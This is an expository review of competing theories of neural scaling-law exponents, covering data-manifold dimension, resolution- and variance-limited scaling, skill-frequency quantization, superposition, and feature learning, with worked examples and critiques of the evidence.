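Theorists disagree about whether all model families should share an exponent. In one account, the exponent depends on how complicated the data is, and in another, on how often different skills are useful. A third account predicts an exponent of 1/3 for a wide range of data and network designs. Most of the evidence for all three comes from small networks or language models, so none can be relied on to predict the exponent for a new vision family.

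### Cutting a surface into regions

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) explains the power law with geometry. Realistic pictures make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. The theory treats them as points on a surface called the data manifold. The manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it.

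The network has to approximate some function on this surface, such as the probability of each category. Suppose N parameters let it divide the surface into about N regions and fit a simple function in each. If the surface is one unit wide and each region has width s, covering the surface takes about s^−d regions, so N ≈ s^−d and s ≈ N^(−1/d).

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such networks compute functions made of flat pieces. If the true function is smooth, a flat piece departs from it by an amount proportional to s², much as a short ruler departs only slightly from a gentle curve. Squaring this gives a squared error proportional to s⁴. Cross-entropy above its floor also grows with the square of small errors, so for both losses

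reducible loss ∝ s⁴ ≈ N^(−4/d), which means α ≈ 4/d

| | d = 8 | d = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Reducible loss removed by ten times the parameters | 68% | 25% |
| Parameters needed to halve the reducible loss | 4 times as many | 256 times as many |
| Parameters needed to halve the width of each region | 256 times as many | 4.3 billion times as many |

The last row suggests why power laws can hold over such a wide range of sizes. When d is large, even an enormous increase in N changes the resolution only modestly.

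The derivation assumes unlimited data and a smooth function with no special structure. With a simpler function, loss can fall faster than 4/d implies. For example, when Sharma and Kaplan added a function of three inputs to a function of six others, the exponent matched the one expected for six inputs rather than nine.

The 4 in 4/d also depends on the assumptions. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives 2/d instead and treats the dimensions it infers from published exponents as order-of-magnitude estimates. The exponents that Henighan and colleagues found for images of increasing resolution (0.24, 0.22 and 0.13) would imply about 17, 18 and 31 dimensions under 4/d, and half as many under 2/d. Larger images plausibly have more dimensions, but testing the theory requires measuring d separately.

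### How well measured dimensions match

Sharma and Kaplan measured d from the vectors in a trained network's last hidden layer by comparing each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than 1.5 times as far away as the first for 44% of points in two dimensions, but for only 4% in eight. The method works well up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d beyond that.

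The theory was most accurate on artificial data. The researchers created random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate them. The students' exponents were close to 4/d throughout.

The tests on real images used convolutional networks with about 5,000 to 70,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The exponent again matched the measured dimension well, but it is uncertain because even the smallest networks overfitted somewhat. On three other image datasets, the power laws were less clear. For language models, the published exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but the measured figure was above 90. This is consistent with 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, but the limit is too far below the published value to be useful for forecasting.

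According to this theory, network design affects the exponent only by changing d. Earlier studies of CIFAR-10 with more powerful networks reported a larger exponent (about 0.5) and a smaller d (about 8) than Sharma and Kaplan found. The dataset alone doesn't determine d, so exponents can differ between families. Two well-trained families with the same measured d but clearly different exponents would be evidence against the theory. Sharma and Kaplan left that comparison to later work.

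More recent results cast doubt on whether a manifold is necessary. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws for networks trained on random walks through graphs, where the data has no obvious manifold. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) studies networks that learn clock arithmetic and finds that the usual methods give a plausible dimension even though no dimension is defined. A power law and a measured d are therefore not enough to show that the geometric explanation is right.

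### When data is the bottleneck

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to cases where data, rather than network size, limits performance. They distinguished two kinds of exponent.

An exponent is resolution-limited when the quantity being increased is the bottleneck, for example when a network grows while data is plentiful. The manifold argument applies here, and the exponent depends on the data. A similar argument works for dataset size, because the typical distance from a new image to the nearest training image shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of training images.

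An exponent is variance-limited when something other than the quantity being scaled limits performance. If a network is already very large for its dataset, widening it mainly reduces random variation around the predictions of an infinitely wide network. The loss then approaches a limit set by the data, and its distance from that limit shrinks as 1/width. Since the parameter count N grows as the square of width at fixed depth, the exponent for N is about 0.5, regardless of the images or the network design.

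Bahri and colleagues tested the variance-limited prediction by training networks of widths from 64 to 11,585 on only 100 examples. The exponent for width was close to 1 for several combinations of dataset and loss. For the resolution-limited case, they trained convolutional networks on standard image datasets. The exponents differed between datasets, and the researchers found the relationship with 4/d "less clear" than on artificial data.

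They then changed the data and measured the exponent for dataset size. Merging the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, into broader ones had no visible effect on the exponent, but adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on the labels. But it also rose with network width, up to a point, so the data alone did not determine it. The exponent for N might respond differently to these changes.

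*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that both kinds of exponent occur together, one for the bottleneck and the other for everything else. Two families with the same design could therefore have different exponents for N because one had too little data. That family could even have the steeper exponent and a higher floor.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

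Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive the exponent from how often skills are useful instead of from geometry. They assume that a network either has or lacks each skill or fact, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th most common skill is useful on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), a network that has learned n skills has a reducible loss proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the loss falls as N^−α.

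A network can learn a skill only if the dataset contains enough examples of it, so if the exponent for N is α, the exponent for dataset size should be α / (α + 1). For example, an exponent of 0.4 for N gives 0.29 for dataset size. In the simplest version of the manifold theory, the exponents for N and dataset size are equal. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many published studies and concluded that the results were too messy to settle the question.

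The theories also differ on whether predictions for individual examples should improve gradually, through finer resolution, or suddenly, when the network gains a skill. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks mastered each puzzle abruptly, but their average loss fell smoothly.

The smooth curves that Henighan and colleagues found for individual images appear to favour gradual improvement, but they also fit the skill theory, because performance on an image that requires many skills would improve gradually too. The skill theory is therefore hard to refute unless researchers can identify the skills independently. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this in a small language model by grouping similar predictions. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory predicts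 1.08.

The skill theory implies that the exponent for N depends on the training data and the objective, because these determine how often each skill reduces the loss. A better network design might store each skill in fewer parameters, which would lower the whole curve without changing its exponent. If two designs trained on the same ample data with the same objective had different exponents, that would be evidence against the simple version of the theory.

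The optimiser, the method that adjusts the weights, may affect the exponent for training time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the prediction for training steps assumes the simplest optimiser, which learns rare skills at a rate proportional to how often they appear. For the puzzles, this gives an exponent of 0.29, while learning skills at a steady pace would give 0.40. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, a more sophisticated optimiser, and measured about 0.45.

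### The case for a single exponent

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a mechanism that depends much less on the data. Networks often represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In a small artificial model with strong overlap, the loss fell as 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies. With weak overlap, the model stored only the most common features, and their frequencies determined the exponent, as in the skill theory. Four families of open language models fitted the strong-overlap case.

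Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add that loss also falls as 1/depth, because layers make similar corrections whose errors partly average out. For a well-trained transformer they write

loss = floor + a / width + b / depth

The parameter count N is roughly 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of width, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−1/3). Data and network design change only the constants a and b. Chinchilla's published exponent for N, 0.34, is close to the predicted 1/3.

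Even if this is right, families can have different fitted exponents for N. In a family that grows only in width, N grows as width squared, so the exponent is 1/2. The floor is also higher because the depth term never shrinks.

The supporting evidence comes from language models, and the vision results are mixed. Most of the exponents for image and video generators are well below one third, although the refit by Finzi and colleagues gives exponents closer to it. The theory also implies that the best ratio of width to depth stays constant as models grow, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the best depth for a ViT classifier grows faster with compute than the best width. They measured classification error, not loss, but their result is still a reason to doubt that the one-third rule applies to image classifiers.

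*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing prediction for text. It calculates the exponent for dataset size from two measured properties of the text, without fitting anything to the networks' losses. The predictions closely matched the results from networks trained on two text collections. Liu and Gore suggest that this theory describes early training, when the networks' predictions are still uncertain, and that the exponent later approaches one third. A similar calculation for photographs, made before training any networks, would be a much stronger test than fitting another curve afterwards.

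### Network design and feature learning

Real networks change their internal features during training, but many mathematical theories treat those features as fixed. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) solved a simplified model in which the features can adapt. For hard tasks, which the initial features suit poorly, the exponent for training time rises from β to 2β / (1 + β), for example from 0.25 to 0.40. A smaller β means a harder task. For easier tasks, the exponent doesn't change.

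The exponent for N stays the same in both cases. Two families could therefore improve at different rates with compute, even if their fully trained models follow the same exponent for size. Bordelon and colleagues support their theory with experiments that include convolutional networks trained on images. In their model, the exponents depend on both the data and the network's initial features, so network design can affect them.

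In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) compared two convolutional designs. They trained 90 small networks on CIFAR-100 and fitted a power law without a floor to the error rate. The exponent was 0.156 for a plain design and 0.106 for MobileNetV2, a design for phones and other small devices. They explain the gap with a formula that multiplies a property of the images by an efficiency factor for each design. But they calculated the efficiency factors from the measured exponents, so the formula's agreement with those exponents doesn't test it.

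The gap in exponents may also come from the choice of sizes. The plain networks had 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters and the MobileNetV2 networks 214,000 to 19.8 million, and both curves flatten as N grows. Refitting the published scores between roughly 0.2 and 5 million parameters, where the families overlap, gives about 0.12 for the plain design and 0.14 for MobileNetV2, which reverses the order. In this experiment, network design had a much clearer effect on the height of the curve than on its exponent. At around 2.5 million parameters, the plain network's error was 26% and MobileNetV2's was 33%.

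### Why a theory of loss doesn't predict accuracy

Most of these theories predict how fast the loss falls, but not the constant in front of the power law. Two families with the same exponent can therefore have very different scores at every size.

Loss and error sometimes fall together, as they did in Sharma and Kaplan's CIFAR-10 experiment. But Henighan's generative models kept improving at classification after their generative loss had almost levelled off. Predicting that from theory would require knowing which of the remaining errors matter for classification.

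The training objective creates a similar problem. If a CLIP encoder ignores details that captions rarely mention, the manifold theory would give it a smaller d, so its loss would fall faster as the encoder grew. It could still do worse on questions that depend on those details.

The exponents for the InternVL and QwenVL families describe benchmark error, not loss, so they are a poor test of any of these theories.
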